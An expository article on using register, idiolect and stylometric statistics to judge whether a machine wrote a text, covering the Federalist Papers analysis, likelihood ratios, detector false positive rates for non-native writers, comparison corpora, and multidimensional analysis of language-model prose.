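# Register and idiolect as evidence that a machine wrote a text, and what imitation does to that evidence

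## What register and idiolect are, and three ways a text can point to a machine

Authorship analysis is the attempt to work out who wrote a text from its wording. For most of its history the candidates were people. Scholars argued over anonymous pamphlets, teachers compared essays that looked copied, and courts asked linguists about confessions and threatening letters. In *Author Identification, Idiolect and Linguistic Uniqueness*, Coulthard (2004) traces the forensic work to Jan Svartvik's analysis of statements that Timothy Evans supposedly dictated to the police. The statements were about the killing of Evans's wife and baby daughter, whom his landlord had in fact murdered. Svartvik showed that the incriminating passages differed measurably in grammar from the rest.

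The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 added a machine to the candidates for who might have written a text. Someone who suspects a machine can still study the wording, much as Svartvik did, but the wording can point to a machine in more than one way, so it helps to have separate names for the things that vary.

### Register, style and idiolect

Register is the way language varies with the situation of use. Biber and Conrad, in *Register, Genre, and Style*, describe a register by its situation, the words and structures common in it, and the reasons those suit the situation. For example, "Ok, see ya later" is an ordinary way to end a conversation but an almost inconceivable way to end a textbook. Friends talking face to face constantly use "I" and "you" and ask many questions, because the other person can answer. News reports contain few of these forms, because the reporter has no one there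 to answer and little reason to mention private feelings. Both registers contain pronouns and nouns, but in different proportions, and very few registers have a word or structure all to themselves. Biber's later measurements therefore use rates. A register can be as broad as academic prose or as narrow as the methods sections of medical papers, and narrower registers can be described more exactly.

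For Biber and Conrad, style reflects aesthetic preference and is associated with particular authors or periods. In *Describing the situational characteristics of registers and genres* (2012), they treat it as independent of the situation. The American statesmen Alexander Hamilton and James Madison, for example, wrote political essays in the complicated, oratorical manner of the *Spectator*, an English periodical of the early eighteenth century. They could have made the same case in short, plain sentences, as other pamphleteers did. A writer can take up, adjust or drop a style in this sense.

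An idiolect is harder to drop than a register. The linguist Bernard Bloch coined the term in 1948, and it now usually means one person's language habits, which persist across topics. In *Beyond "AI Language"*, Rudnicka and Juzek (2026) distinguish idiolect from style because an idiolect emerges from a person's history of using the language, not from choice. Coulthard's example is the Unabomber, who sent bombs through the American post from 1978 to 1995. After the *Washington Post* printed the bomber's 35,000-word manifesto, a man told the FBI that it sounded like his brother, and cited the phrase "cool-headed logician". The FBI found the brother in a cabin in Montana.

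A linguist working for the defence objected that anyone can use any word at any time, and picked out twelve items that the manifesto shared with an earlier article from the cabin, among them "clearly", "moreover" and "presumably". The FBI searched the internet and found some 3 million documents containing at least one of the twelve. Only 69 contained all of them, and every one was a copy of the manifesto, so the writer's idiolect showed in the combination of items. Coulthard nonetheless rejects the phrase "linguistic fingerprint", because a fingerprint is complete every time, whereas even a very long text contains only part of its writer's habits. Whether everyone has a unique idiolect is disputed, and Johnson and Wright, in *Identifying idiolect in forensic authorship attribution*, acknowledge that the theory is hard to support with data.

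### Counting small words

Stylometry is the statistical comparison of texts by their features, which can be anything countable, such as contractions, passives, commas or the word "of". Its most famous case is the *Federalist Papers*, 85 essays that Hamilton, Madison and John Jay published in 1787 and 1788, under the shared name Publius, to win support for the United States Constitution. Hamilton and Madison left conflicting accounts of who wrote what, and the authorship of twelve papers remained in doubt. The statisticians Mosteller and Wallace took up the problem in a 1964 book, which they summarised in advance in a journal article, *Inference in an Authorship Problem* (1963).

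Average sentence length did not distinguish Hamilton from Madison, since it was 34.55 words in Hamilton's undisputed papers and 34.59 in Madison's. Words such as "war" were no better, because their rate depends on the subject. Mosteller and Wallace relied mainly on function words, the articles, prepositions and conjunctions that writers need whatever the topic. Hamilton used "upon" about three times in every thousand words, while Madison used it about once in six thousand.

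Few words separate two writers as cleanly as that, so the method has to add up many weak clues. One of their worked examples shows how. Suppose that Hamilton's rate for "also" is 0.25 per thousand words and Madison's is 0.5, and that a paper of 2,000 words contains the word four times. Under the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for rare events, a count of four has a probability of 0.00158 if Hamilton wrote the paper and 0.0153 if Madison did. The likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Here it is about 10 in Madison's favour. What someone should then believe depends on where they started:

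initial odds × likelihood ratio = final odds

A reader who thought Hamilton and Madison equally likely to be the author should now favour Madison by 10 to 1. A reader who began at 999 to 1 for Hamilton should still favour Hamilton, at about 100 to 1. If the words occur independently of one another, their ratios multiply, so many weak clues together can outweigh almost any starting opinion. Nerbonne (2007), in *The Exact Analysis of Text*, lists this combining of frequent but individually weak words among the main things later researchers took from the study.

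Words are not quite independent, so Mosteller and Wallace reduced their odds to allow for that and for other approximations. The odds still favored Madison as the author of all twelve papers, with the weakest support, 80 to 1, for No. 55. Jeong and Rockova (2025) reanalyzed the essays with modern tools in *From Small to Large Language Models* and also attributed them to Madison. Their best classifier, a small statistical model that used function words, outperformed the numerical representations of text that they took from large language models. Function words still have a key role in the field, according to *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026), though stylometrists have never agreed on a single list of them.

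Mosteller and Wallace worked under favorable conditions, with about 94,000 words that were certainly Hamilton's, 114,000 that were certainly Madison's, and only two candidates. In a simpler side analysis, they also found that their method looked better on the papers they had used to choose the words than on fresh ones. Their score separated the two men by 6.9 standard deviations on the original papers but by only 4.5 on the fresh papers. They did not take their largest odds, millions to one, at face value, because their calculation did not account for what they called "outrageous events", such as Madison heavily rewriting Hamilton's drafts. A program that imitates a named writer, or rewrites that writer's draft, is the same kind of event, and it is no longer rare.

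### How a language model comes to write the way it does

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next in a text. As Jeong and Rockova set out, the probability of a whole passage is then a product of such steps:

P(w₁, …, w_T) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(w_T | w₁, …, w_{T−1})

The program writes by picking a next word according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. The probabilities come from the model's parameters, billions of numbers that developers adjust during training to make the words that actually come next in an enormous body of text more probable.

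A model at this stage only continues text. If given a question, it may well produce a second one, as if continuing a page of exam questions. Developers then turn it into an assistant through instruction tuning, which trains it on instructions paired with suitable answers and usually also on people's ratings of its answers. After tuning, a model that could continue a chat log or a sermon with equal ease answers nearly everything in the manner of a helpful reply. Rudnicka and Juzek argue that the raters' preferences leave traces in the output. They offer this as an explanation, and it is plausible, but they measured only finished models.

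The result differs from one product to the next. In *Each AI Chatbot Has Its Own Distinctive Writing Style* (Scientific American, 2025), Rudnicka compared short texts on diabetes from ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. ChatGPT used "glucose" more than twice as often as "sugar", while Gemini did the reverse. Stable habits that distinguish one model's output from another's make up a model idiolect. Rudnicka and Juzek note that the term doesn't imply a mind or a person behind the habits. Machine prose also isn't always stiff, though many people believe it is. When the two researchers gave six contemporary models the same prompts about health misinformation, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 produced over 30,000 contractions per million words and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini about 1,200.

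People can also get a model to write like someone else, either by prompting it or by training it. In prompted imitation, a user describes the style or pastes in samples of it. The model does not change. The prompt becomes part of the preceding text on which each next word depends, and its influence ends when it is removed. In trained imitation, someone adjusts the model's parameters on the writing to be imitated (fine-tuning), which changes the probabilities behind everything the model writes afterwards. The difference could matter a great deal to an analyst, because a prompt usually works with habits the model already has, while training can change those habits. Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, reports that when OpenAI's GPT-4o imitated literary authors, its imitations of each author resembled one another but could still be told apart from the author's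 real texts.

### Three questions about one message

A person who has to judge a doubtful text, which forensic linguists call the questioned text, can put three separate questions to it:

1. Does it fit its situation as human writing does?
2. Does it show the habits of a known model?
3. Does it match the person said to have written it, judging by texts that are certainly that person's (the known texts)?

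People often treat these as one question, "does it sound like AI?", and miss the differences between them. Suppose Marta rents a flat from Dan, and one evening he gets a text message from her number: "Hello Dan. I wanted to let you know that the boiler has stopped working again. It would be greatly appreciated if someone could look at it before the weekend. Thank you for your understanding."

This is an odd text message between two people who have known each other for years. It has no contractions or abbreviations, uses the passive where most people would write "could you", and ends with a stock phrase from a business letter. The register alone gives Dan some reason to suspect a chatbot.

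He has almost no evidence from model habits. The message is 34 words long, and Rudnicka and Juzek used samples of 10,000 words to profile their models. A polite closing line is not specific to any one product.

Then Dan scrolls up and finds that four years of Marta's messages, the earliest from before ChatGPT existed, read just like this one, down to "greatly appreciated". Marta learned English as an adult, largely from official letters. The message matches its supposed author very well, and the peculiarity that looked like a machine's is her own.

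If Marta's earlier messages were all lower case and full of abbreviations, this message would not match them, and its odd register would count for more. Even then, the mismatch would show only that Marta probably did not compose the message unaided. A neighbour might have typed it, or a translation program might have produced it. It would take further evidence to make the mismatch a sign that a machine wrote the message.

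### Putting numbers on a test

Marta is also the kind of writer that automatic detectors tend to misjudge. A detector is software that scores a text as human or machine written, and Mikros lists high error rates for people who write English as a second language among the main weaknesses of current detectors. Two measures of such errors are common, and a toy example can illustrate both. Suppose a detector gives four machine texts the scores 9, 8, 6 and 3, and four human texts the scores 7, 4, 2 and 1, and a teacher treats anything above 5 as machine written.

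The false positive rate is the share of human texts that the test wrongly labels as machine written. One of the four human texts, with a score of 7, is above the teacher's line, so the rate is 25%.

The AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that a method scores a random machine text above a random human one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and anything lower is worse than guessing. Here the machine text scores higher in thirteen of the sixteen possible pairs of a machine text and a human one, so the AUC is 0.81.

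The same scores give the likelihood ratio of a flag. Three of the four machine texts score above the line, compared with one of the four human texts, so a flag is three times as probable for a machine text as for a human one. This is much weaker evidence than four uses of "also" in the *Federalist* example. If the teacher raises the line to 7, no human text scores above it, but the detector catches only two of the four machine texts. The AUC stays at 0.81 because it does not depend on the line. A detector can therefore have a high AUC and a false positive rate that no school or court should accept.

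All of these figures describe how a method performed on the texts it was tested on, and imitation changes the texts. It may weaken each of the three kinds of evidence to a different degree. Asking for a casual tone directly changes register, since users readily think to ask for contractions and abbreviations. Hardly anyone thinks to ask for a different rate of "of", so a model's own habits may survive the same request. The match with a named person may depend on whether the imitator supplied a few samples or trained a model on years of that person's letters. Only tests against both prompted and trained imitation can show how much each kind of evidence weakens.

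## Setting the question and choosing the comparison texts

Suppose that Marta, the tenant who learned English as an adult, takes an evening course and hands in a 600-word essay that her teacher finds too smooth. The teacher wants to know whether AI wrote it. Nobody can test that question as it stands, because the answer could be "partly" for several different reasons. Marta may have written a draft and had a chatbot polish the English. She may have had a chatbot write the draft and then reworked it, or given it her old essays and asked for a new one that sounded like them. She may also have written every word herself.

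These histories matter to the outcome because many rules on academic writing allow polishing but forbid disguising a machine's draft. They also affect the likelihood ratio, which compares two hypotheses, such as "Marta wrote this unaided" and "a model drafted this and Marta edited it". The teacher needs comparison texts that show what writing produced each way looks like.

### Who supplied the content and who supplied the wording

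*D2C-Routing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the origin of a text's content from the origin of its wording, a scheme taken from HART, a collection of human, machine and mixed texts. Each origin can be human or machine, which gives four cases. A single "AI score" cannot tell a polished human draft from a reworked machine draft, because both tend to get middling scores.

In *Beyond the Final Actor*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2026) searched the HART texts for traces of the drafter that survive editing. They used a program that labels how each clause relates to its neighbours, for example by elaborating on them, giving a cause, placing them in time or attributing a claim to someone. Human drafts had more attribution and time relations than model drafts, and fewer elaboration and cause relations. Editing left most of this difference in place. On a scale where 1 means identical proportions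 of these relations, human texts scored 0.92 on average against their own polished versions, but 0.84 against model-generated ones. Individual texts varied by about 0.1 around such averages, so this tendency across many documents could not show who drafted a single essay.

Together with the definitions of idiolect and imitation, these results suggest what to expect from each history:

| What happened | Organisation of the content | Wording | Match with the person's known texts |
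|---|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it unaided | Human | Within the human range for the register and date | Close |
| A person wrote it and a model polished it | Human | Model habits | Weak in wording |
| A model drafted it and a person edited it | Model | Mixed | Patchy, closest where the person rewrote most |
| A model generated all of it | Model | Model habits | Weak |
| A model generated it in imitation of the person | Model | Moves towards the person's | Closest on habits that are easy to notice |

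The predictions about known texts and about imitation are expectations, which only tests can confirm.

Even the four cases without imitation are hard to separate. Li and colleagues built a detector for them and limited it to wrongly placing at most 1% of other texts in any given class. It recognised 99% of the human texts, 84% of the polished ones, 74% of the fully generated ones and 75% of the machine texts that someone had reworked to look human. The average was 83%, but it fell to 60% on essays and 31% on creative writing when the detector had not trained on that genre. Chen and colleagues reached an average of 86% on their own division of the same collection. Their detector was least able to distinguish reworked machine drafts from fully generated texts.

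Commercial detectors don't usually try to draw these distinctions with their single score, and *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) shows the problem this causes. The study used 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrote each abstract to improve the prose and, separately, wrote a new one from the article. For abstracts from 2013 to 2015, the detector Pangram flagged none of the originals, 64% of the rewritten versions and 97% of the new ones. A flag is therefore very strong evidence that someone used a model, but very weak evidence that the model composed the abstract rather than rewrote it, with a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5 (97 divided by 64). A teacher who forbids machine drafts but allows polishing learns very little from a flag.

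A detector's labels need to be interpreted as carefully as its scores. Some detectors can label a text "mixed", and *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two of them on application essays from before ChatGPT. It found low false positive rates when only the label "AI" counted as AI use, and much higher rates when "mixed" counted too. For GPTZero, counting "mixed" and accepting less confident verdicts raised the rate about tenfold. Applicants who submitted several essays also had several chances of being falsely flagged.

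A text can also be mixed by paragraph, with one from a model and the next from a person. Detectors that classify a document only as a whole miss this, and *MixDetect* (2026) describes newer methods that try to locate the machine-written part, in some cases word by word. Hand editing seems to be the hardest case. In *LLMTrace* (2025), detectors did well on texts in which a model had filled a gap or continued a human opening, but much worse on machine texts that people had edited.

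### Human texts from the same situation and the same kind of writer

Once the hypotheses are fixed, the analyst should choose the human comparison texts first, because they determine how often a person's writing will be mistaken for a machine's. They should share the questioned text's register. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, show a sound way to use them. In each of five registers, from recorded conversation to BBC news, they measured how far one random sample of human texts lay from another, then tested whether a model's texts lay further away. The texts of all seven models did, but which model came closest to the human texts changed with the register. If an analyst compared Marta's essay with news reports, the result would combine the difference between essays and news with any difference between people and machines.

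Language background matters just as much. Suppose a detector flags 90% of machine essays, 1% of essays by native speakers and 30% of essays by people who learned English as adults. A flag then has a likelihood ratio of 90 for a native speaker, but only 3 for Marta, who learned English as an adult. A teacher who used the native speakers' ratio would overstate the evidence against her thirtyfold, before considering how common machine-written essays are in the class.

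The imbalance in this example is realistic. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, and on essays by American eighth-graders. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that the detectors wrongly labelled more than half of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated but made almost no errors on the eighth-graders' essays. The TOEFL essays that every detector flagged had unusually low perplexity, meaning that a language model could easily predict their wording. When the researchers simplified the vocabulary of the eighth-graders' essays, the detectors began to flag those too.

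That result came from detectors that are now old. Turnitin, which sells detection software to schools, replied that its tool showed a significant gap only on texts shorter than its 300-word minimum, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). The paper also mentions anecdotal evidence that both people and detectors mistake autistic writers' styles for AI.

The largest retest is *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026). It used 135,389 documents by non-native speakers, mostly academic manuscripts and application essays, from an editing company that kept both the original and the version edited by native speakers. About 105,000 of the pairs date from 2018 to 2022, and the paper treats these as human. On the originals from that period, the false positive rates of 13 freely available detectors ranged from 0% to 100%. Six detectors flagged at least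 88% of the documents, three flagged between 17% and 25%, and four flagged less than 1%.

Park and colleagues applied one cutoff to all 13 detectors. A tool that flags everything probably has the wrong cutoff for this material, so the highest figures are weak evidence of bias. They also had no native speakers' originals to compare with and no machine texts, so a rate of 0% may only mean that a detector rarely flags anything. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026), Binoculars, the detector with that rate, was set to flag 1% of human abstracts and missed more than two-thirds of the machine rewrites from every model tested.

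The editing results are more informative because the author and the content stay the same. After a human editor had worked on the documents, one detector's false positive rate fell from 17% to 8%, while another's rose from 25% to 32%. Editing can make a human-written manuscript more or less likely to be flagged, depending on the detector.

Commercial detectors, which Park and colleagues did not test, do better on published prose. In Nakajima and Mizuno's study, Pangram flagged only 1 of 5,000 human abstracts. But those abstracts came from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, a leading American journal, and Marta's essay differs from them in both register and writer, so the figure does not carry over to her.

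### A human baseline that moves

The comparison texts must also be written by humans, which can't be assumed of texts written since the end of 2022. Nieth and colleagues therefore used only human texts from before ChatGPT's release, and Nakajima and Mizuno's abstracts appeared between 2009 and 2018. The drawback of older texts is that human writing has changed since then.

In *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing*, Colando, Franke and colleagues (2026) measured the change in an introductory statistics class at Carnegie Mellon University, using 1,619 student reports from spring 2021 to autumn 2025. The assignment and its four datasets stayed the same throughout. They used Biber's grammatical features for comparing registers to train a classifier to separate the 2021 and 2022 reports from texts by four language models and articles by professional statisticians. It correctly classified 99.46%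 of the held-out test texts and labelled none of the early student reports as machine-written.

That accuracy probably overstates how well the method works. The machine texts were continuations of published research articles, not student reports, so the classifier could rely partly on the difference between a journal article and a homework assignment. This problem affects the shift over time less, since the students were doing the same assignment. Reports from 2024 and 2025 moved towards a mixture of the machine and expert styles, though very few looked fully machine-written. Average word length rose by 0.89 standard deviations, and the use of present participles such as "analysing" rose by 0.93. The opening and closing parts of the reports changed most. The verb "enhance" appeared 14 times in the 691 earlier reports and 122 times in the 758 later ones, while "underscore" went from no uses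 to 35.

Students could produce this drift by pasting in a chatbot's sentences or merely by absorbing its vocabulary. Unscripted speech helps to separate the two, because the speakers have no chatbot's text in front of them. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, compared 22.1 million words of unscripted science and technology podcasts from before and after 2022. Of the 20 words they tracked that language models overuse, 14 became more common, and use of the group as a whole rose moderately but significantly. Among 87 synonyms of words on the list, about as many fell as rose.

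Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, used a much larger sample of 824,634 unscripted podcast episodes, which now runs to April 2026. They estimated how often speakers would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by combining the use of other words that had followed the same trend until its release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% above that estimate between 13 and 18 months after the release, but 15% below it in the last six months of data. They suggest that speakers began to avoid the word once it became associated with chatbots, and that OpenAI's newer models also stopped favouring it. Use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained elevated.

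They also ran an experiment on how people pick up such words. A chatbot played a picture-guessing game with 496 people and used one of two synonyms for each object, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. This single session cannot show how long the effect lasts, but it does show that a person can produce a model's preferred word without the model's help.

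A word that a model overuses is weaker evidence of machine writing in an essay from 2026 than in one from late 2022, because more people now use it unaided. Comparison with old human texts will therefore make some current writers look like machines. Recent texts can make machine writing look normal, because some of the "human" examples, or some of Marta's own known texts, may be partly a chatbot's work.

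Pangram flagged none of Karr and colleagues' abstracts from 2013 to 2015 but 15% of the unmodified ones from 2023 to 2025, including 2% in chemistry and 27% in theology. It flagged no theology abstracts from the earlier years, so the field's usual style cannot explain its higher rate. Some theologians may have used chatbots, or their own prose may have drifted, and the flags alone are not enough to tell which. The best remedy is to use two human baselines, one from before ChatGPT and one of recent writing done under supervision, such as exam answers. Exam answers differ from essays in register, so the recent baseline is also imperfect, but a conclusion that holds against both is safer.

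### Which machine texts to compare

Saying that "a model" wrote a text is no more specific than saying that "a person" did. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 versions of models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite 4,000 human abstracts. They trained detectors on these rewrites and set each to flag 1% of human abstracts. Detectors trained on the version being tested caught a median of 99.9% of its rewrites. Detectors trained only on the same company's earlier versions still caught at least 85% in 18 of 20 cases, but they caught only 26.6% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer. Those two versions also had the vocabularies that differed most from their predecessors'.

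Training a detector on newer models does not always make it better. Detectors trained on OpenAI's three latest versions caught at most 0.2% of the rewrites by GPT-4. A model's generation mattered more than the company that made it. A detector trained on GPT-4o from November 2024 caught 99.5% of the rewrites by a Meta model of the same period.

It might seem safest to compare the questioned text with every version at once, but this accuses more innocent people. Nakajima and Mizuno ran all 23 detectors side by side and counted an abstract as flagged if any one of them fired. If the detectors made their 1% errors independently, the share of human abstracts flagged would be

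1 − 0.99²³ ≈ 0.21

Their errors partly overlapped, so together they flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all the versions flagged only 0.8%, but it missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

The date of the questioned text limits which models need comparing, because nobody can have used a model that did not yet exist. For an essay from March 2025, the analyst can drop every later version and keep those in use at the time, including older ones. The analyst should then measure the false positive rate by running the whole set of comparisons on human texts, not by adding up the rates of the individual comparisons.

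The instructions behind the machine texts matter as much as the model version. Nakajima and Mizuno trained their detectors on rewrites of human abstracts, so their results apply to text that a model polished, not to essays it wrote from scratch. Nieth and colleagues criticise tests in which a model continues a long human passage, because the passage already shows it the patterns of the register. They instead described the situation to the model and let it work out how to write. An analyst should produce the machine texts the way the suspected writer is supposed to have produced the disputed one. If the suspicion is that a model imitated Marta, the comparison texts should come from models given samples of her writing, not from a chatbot writing in its default style.

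The comparison texts also need to match in content. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, tested imitation in emails, text messages and tweets. For each kind of text, they had GPT-4o rewrite one passage by an uninvolved author in the style of each target author. Because the content stayed the same, it could not explain differences between the imitations.

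### How much text

Published tests give rough minimum lengths. Nieth and colleagues say Biber's features become stable at about 400 tokens (words, punctuation marks or pieces of words), and they cut all their human and machine texts to about that length to save computing time. Zeng and Nini used 2,000 tokens of known writing and 500 of questioned writing for each Twitter user. The researchers chose these sizes for their own methods, and reaching them does not make a result reliable.

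The Poisson distribution from the *Federalist* example shows why a minimum length is needed. Suppose Marta uses "however" five times per thousand words. A 400-word text by her would contain it twice on average, but there is a 13.5% chance that it contains none, so its absence would be almost no evidence that someone else wrote the text. A 2,000-word text would contain it ten times on average, and the chance of finding none is about 1 in 22,000.

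Her 600-word essay is above the lower threshold. Her 34-word text message about the boiler is far below it, and Dan could reach 500 tokens only by joining many messages, as Zeng and Nini did with tweets. The joined messages would have to come from the same register and period, and all of them would have to be in doubt for the same reason. If Marta wrote half of them and a chatbot wrote the rest, the combined text would match neither.

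## Measuring whether a text fits its register

Marta's teacher now has her 600-word essay, a set of human essays from the same kind of course, and a set of machine essays, and needs to find out whether Marta's essay fits its situation the way human essays do. A single feature won't settle that, since some people use contractions in essays and others never do. Linguists therefore use a method called multidimensional analysis, in which they count many features and look at which ones tend to appear together. Most studies of how well machine texts fit their register use some version of it.

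### How multidimensional analysis works

The American linguist Douglas Biber developed the method in the 1980s to compare speech with writing. Biber (2014), in *Multi-Dimensional analysis*, recalls counting grammatical features by hand for a pilot study until a supervisor mentioned that electronic collections of texts existed. Biber then wrote a program to do the counting. The first version counted 41 features, and the version used for Biber's 1988 book, which most later researchers follow, counted 67.

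In the first of four steps, the program counts each feature in each text and converts the count to a rate, usually per 1,000 words, so that long and short texts are comparable.

It then standardises the rates. Nouns occur by the hundred in 1,000 words and contractions by the handful, so adding raw rates together would mostly measure nouns. The standardised rate shows how many standard deviations a text lies above or below the average of a large reference collection:

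standardised rate = (rate in this text − average rate) / standard deviation

The third step is factor analysis, a statistical procedure that finds features whose rates vary together across the collection. Texts with many contractions, for example, also tend to have many uses of "I" and "you" and relatively few nouns. Each group of features becomes a dimension. Every feature in the group has a loading, a number whose size shows how strongly the feature belongs to the group and whose sign shows which end of the dimension it is on.

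The last step is to score each text on each dimension. The simplest way is to add up the standardised rates of the features with positive loadings and subtract the rates of those with negative loadings. Some researchers weight each rate by the feature's loading.

A person still has to interpret each dimension. *Textual dimensions in speech and writing* (2012), the online edition of a chapter from Biber's book, bases this interpretation on the assumption that features occur together because they share a communicative function. For example, Biber's first dimension is "involved versus informational". The involved end has contractions, "I" and "you", present-tense verbs, questions, and what Biber calls private verbs, such as "think" and "feel". People talking in real time about their own concerns need all of these. The informational end has nouns, prepositions, long words and adjectives placed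 before nouns, which suit a writer who has time to pack facts into sentences.

Researchers find a similar dimension when they analyse only spoken or only written texts, so it does not simply separate speech from writing. Biber reports that such a dimension comes out first in nearly every study of this kind, in languages as different as Somali and Korean.

Marta's essay can serve as an example. All the numbers in this table are invented:

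| Feature | Count in 600 words | Rate per 1,000 words | Average in the reference collection | Standard deviation | Standardised rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractions | 3 | 5 | 14 | 18 | −0.50 |
| First-person pronouns | 6 | 10 | 28 | 24 | −0.75 |
| Private verbs | 6 | 10 | 18 | 10 | −0.80 |
| Nouns | 150 | 250 | 180 | 35 | +2.00 |
| Adjectives before nouns | 48 | 80 | 60 | 20 | +1.00 |

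The first three features belong to the involved end and the last two to the informational end, so the score is

(−0.50 − 0.75 − 0.80) − (2.00 + 1.00) = −5.05

A real score on this dimension uses 28 features, but the arithmetic is the same. The negative result places the essay well towards the informational end.

That alone is not evidence that a machine wrote the essay, because essays are supposed to be informational. Suppose that human essays from the same course average −3.8, with a standard deviation of 1.5 (also invented). Marta's essay is then about 0.8 standard deviations below the average, and if the scores follow a bell curve, roughly one human essay in five scores that low or lower. The same score would be very unusual for a transcript of a chat between friends.

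### The noun-heavy style of instruction-tuned models

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, used Biber's features to compare human and model writing. They collected 12,000 human texts of six kinds, including podcast transcripts, news, fiction and academic articles, and cut two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. Every model received the first passage and was asked to write 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction. The researchers compared each continuation with the human author's second passage, and repeated the experiment on another 12,000 texts.

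The study tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3. For Llama, it could also include the base models, which have not been instruction-tuned.

All four instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses at two to five times the human rate, with GPT-4o highest at 5.3 times. In these clauses, an "-ing" verb adds an action to the sentence. One of GPT-4o's sentences contains two: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." The four models also used nominalisations, nouns made from verbs or adjectives such as "development" and "robustness", at 1.5 to 2 times the human rate, with GPT-4o at 2.1 times.

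These habits make prose dense with information, and the models kept them even when continuing informal speech. Their vocabulary didn't adapt to the situation either. The word "tapestry" appeared in 23% of GPT-4o's passages, and although it might pass unnoticed in a novel, it is conspicuous in a news report or a television script.

GPT-4o used the agentless passive, as in "the boiler was repaired", about half as often as people did, contrary to a common belief about machine prose. The "greatly appreciated" in Marta's text message to her landlord is a passive of this kind, so it is a poor reason to suspect that GPT-4o wrote the message. Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, likewise found that an earlier model, ChatGPT-3.5, tended to avoid passives.

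They also found that ChatGPT-3.5 adapted less to the register than people do. They compared 50 student essays and 50 Wikipedia entries with texts that the model wrote on the same topics in November 2023. The human essays and entries differed sharply on the main pattern in the use of common function words. The model's essays and entries were indistinguishable on that pattern when the researchers told it to pretend to be a college student for the essays and to write an encyclopedia page for the entries. Plainer requests produced some difference, but less than between the human texts. The study is weak evidence about current chatbots because it used only 100 human texts and one model that is now old, but it shows that a text can fail to fit its register by looking too much like another register, as a student essay may look too much like an encyclopedia entry.

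### Comparing whole collections of texts

Reinhart's models failed to match the style even when given 500 words of it. Most chatbot users provide no such passage, so the chatbot has to infer the register.

Nieth and colleagues tested this case by giving models descriptions of the situation instead of opening passages. For a conversation, the description included the speakers' ages and jobs, how they knew each other, where they were and what they talked about, among other details. The seven instruction-tuned models were Apertus, two sizes each of Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Google's Gemma 3, and two versions of Meta's Llama. The study covered five registers: recorded conversation, introductions to research papers, wikiHow instructions, short stories from an online forum and BBC news reports. For each register, they compared 600 human texts with 600 by each model.

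Nieth and colleagues used the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure sensitive to two faults that comparing averages would miss. A model could use contractions at the right average rate but equally often in every text, which people do not do. It could also match the rate of every feature separately and still combine the features oddly.

It treats each text as a point with 67 coordinates, one for the standardised rate of each feature. A function k gives the similarity of any two texts x and y:

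k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

Here ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the two points. The similarity is 1 if the texts have identical rates, and it falls towards 0 as they move apart. The constant σ determines how quickly it falls, and the researchers set it from the typical distance between human texts. The squared discrepancy then compares the average similarity within each collection with the average similarity between them:

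MMD² = average k(human, human) + average k(machine, machine) − 2 × average k(human, machine)

If both collections come from the same population, a human text is about as similar to a machine text as to another human text, and the result is close to zero. If the average similarity is instead 0.40 among the human texts, 0.46 among the machine texts and 0.41 between the two, the result is 0.40 + 0.46 − 2 × 0.41 = 0.04.

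Whether 0.04 is large depends on how much human texts differ from one another. Nearly all the discrepancies between two human samples from the same register were below about 0.0025, so the invented figure of 0.04 would be about sixteen times what chance normally produces.

Every model fell outside that human range. Recorded conversation was especially hard to imitate, with discrepancies many times further above the human baseline than those for wikiHow instructions. All seven models wrote conversations that were less involved, in Biber's sense, than real ones. They also overused constructions such as "the friend with whom I stayed", where most speakers would say "the friend I stayed with".

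The size of the gap in conversation needs some caution, because the human texts were transcripts of real speech, while the models had to make up a dialogue. A person inventing a conversation would probably also leave out much of what real speech contains, and the study included no dialogue invented by people for comparison. The gap shows that models do not write like transcripts, but only tests on replies on social platforms and other casual writing can show how far they are from a person typing casually.

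Adding one, two or three human texts to the prompt as examples of the register helped only a little in most cases, and no model reached the human range in any register. The main exception was the smallest Llama model, which began far from the human stories and news reports and moved much closer once it had examples. For conversation, that model did better with one example than with two or three. Rewording the instructions mattered even less. Four alternative prompts for conversation, with different order, tone and phrasing, changed the models' distances from the human texts but not their ranking.

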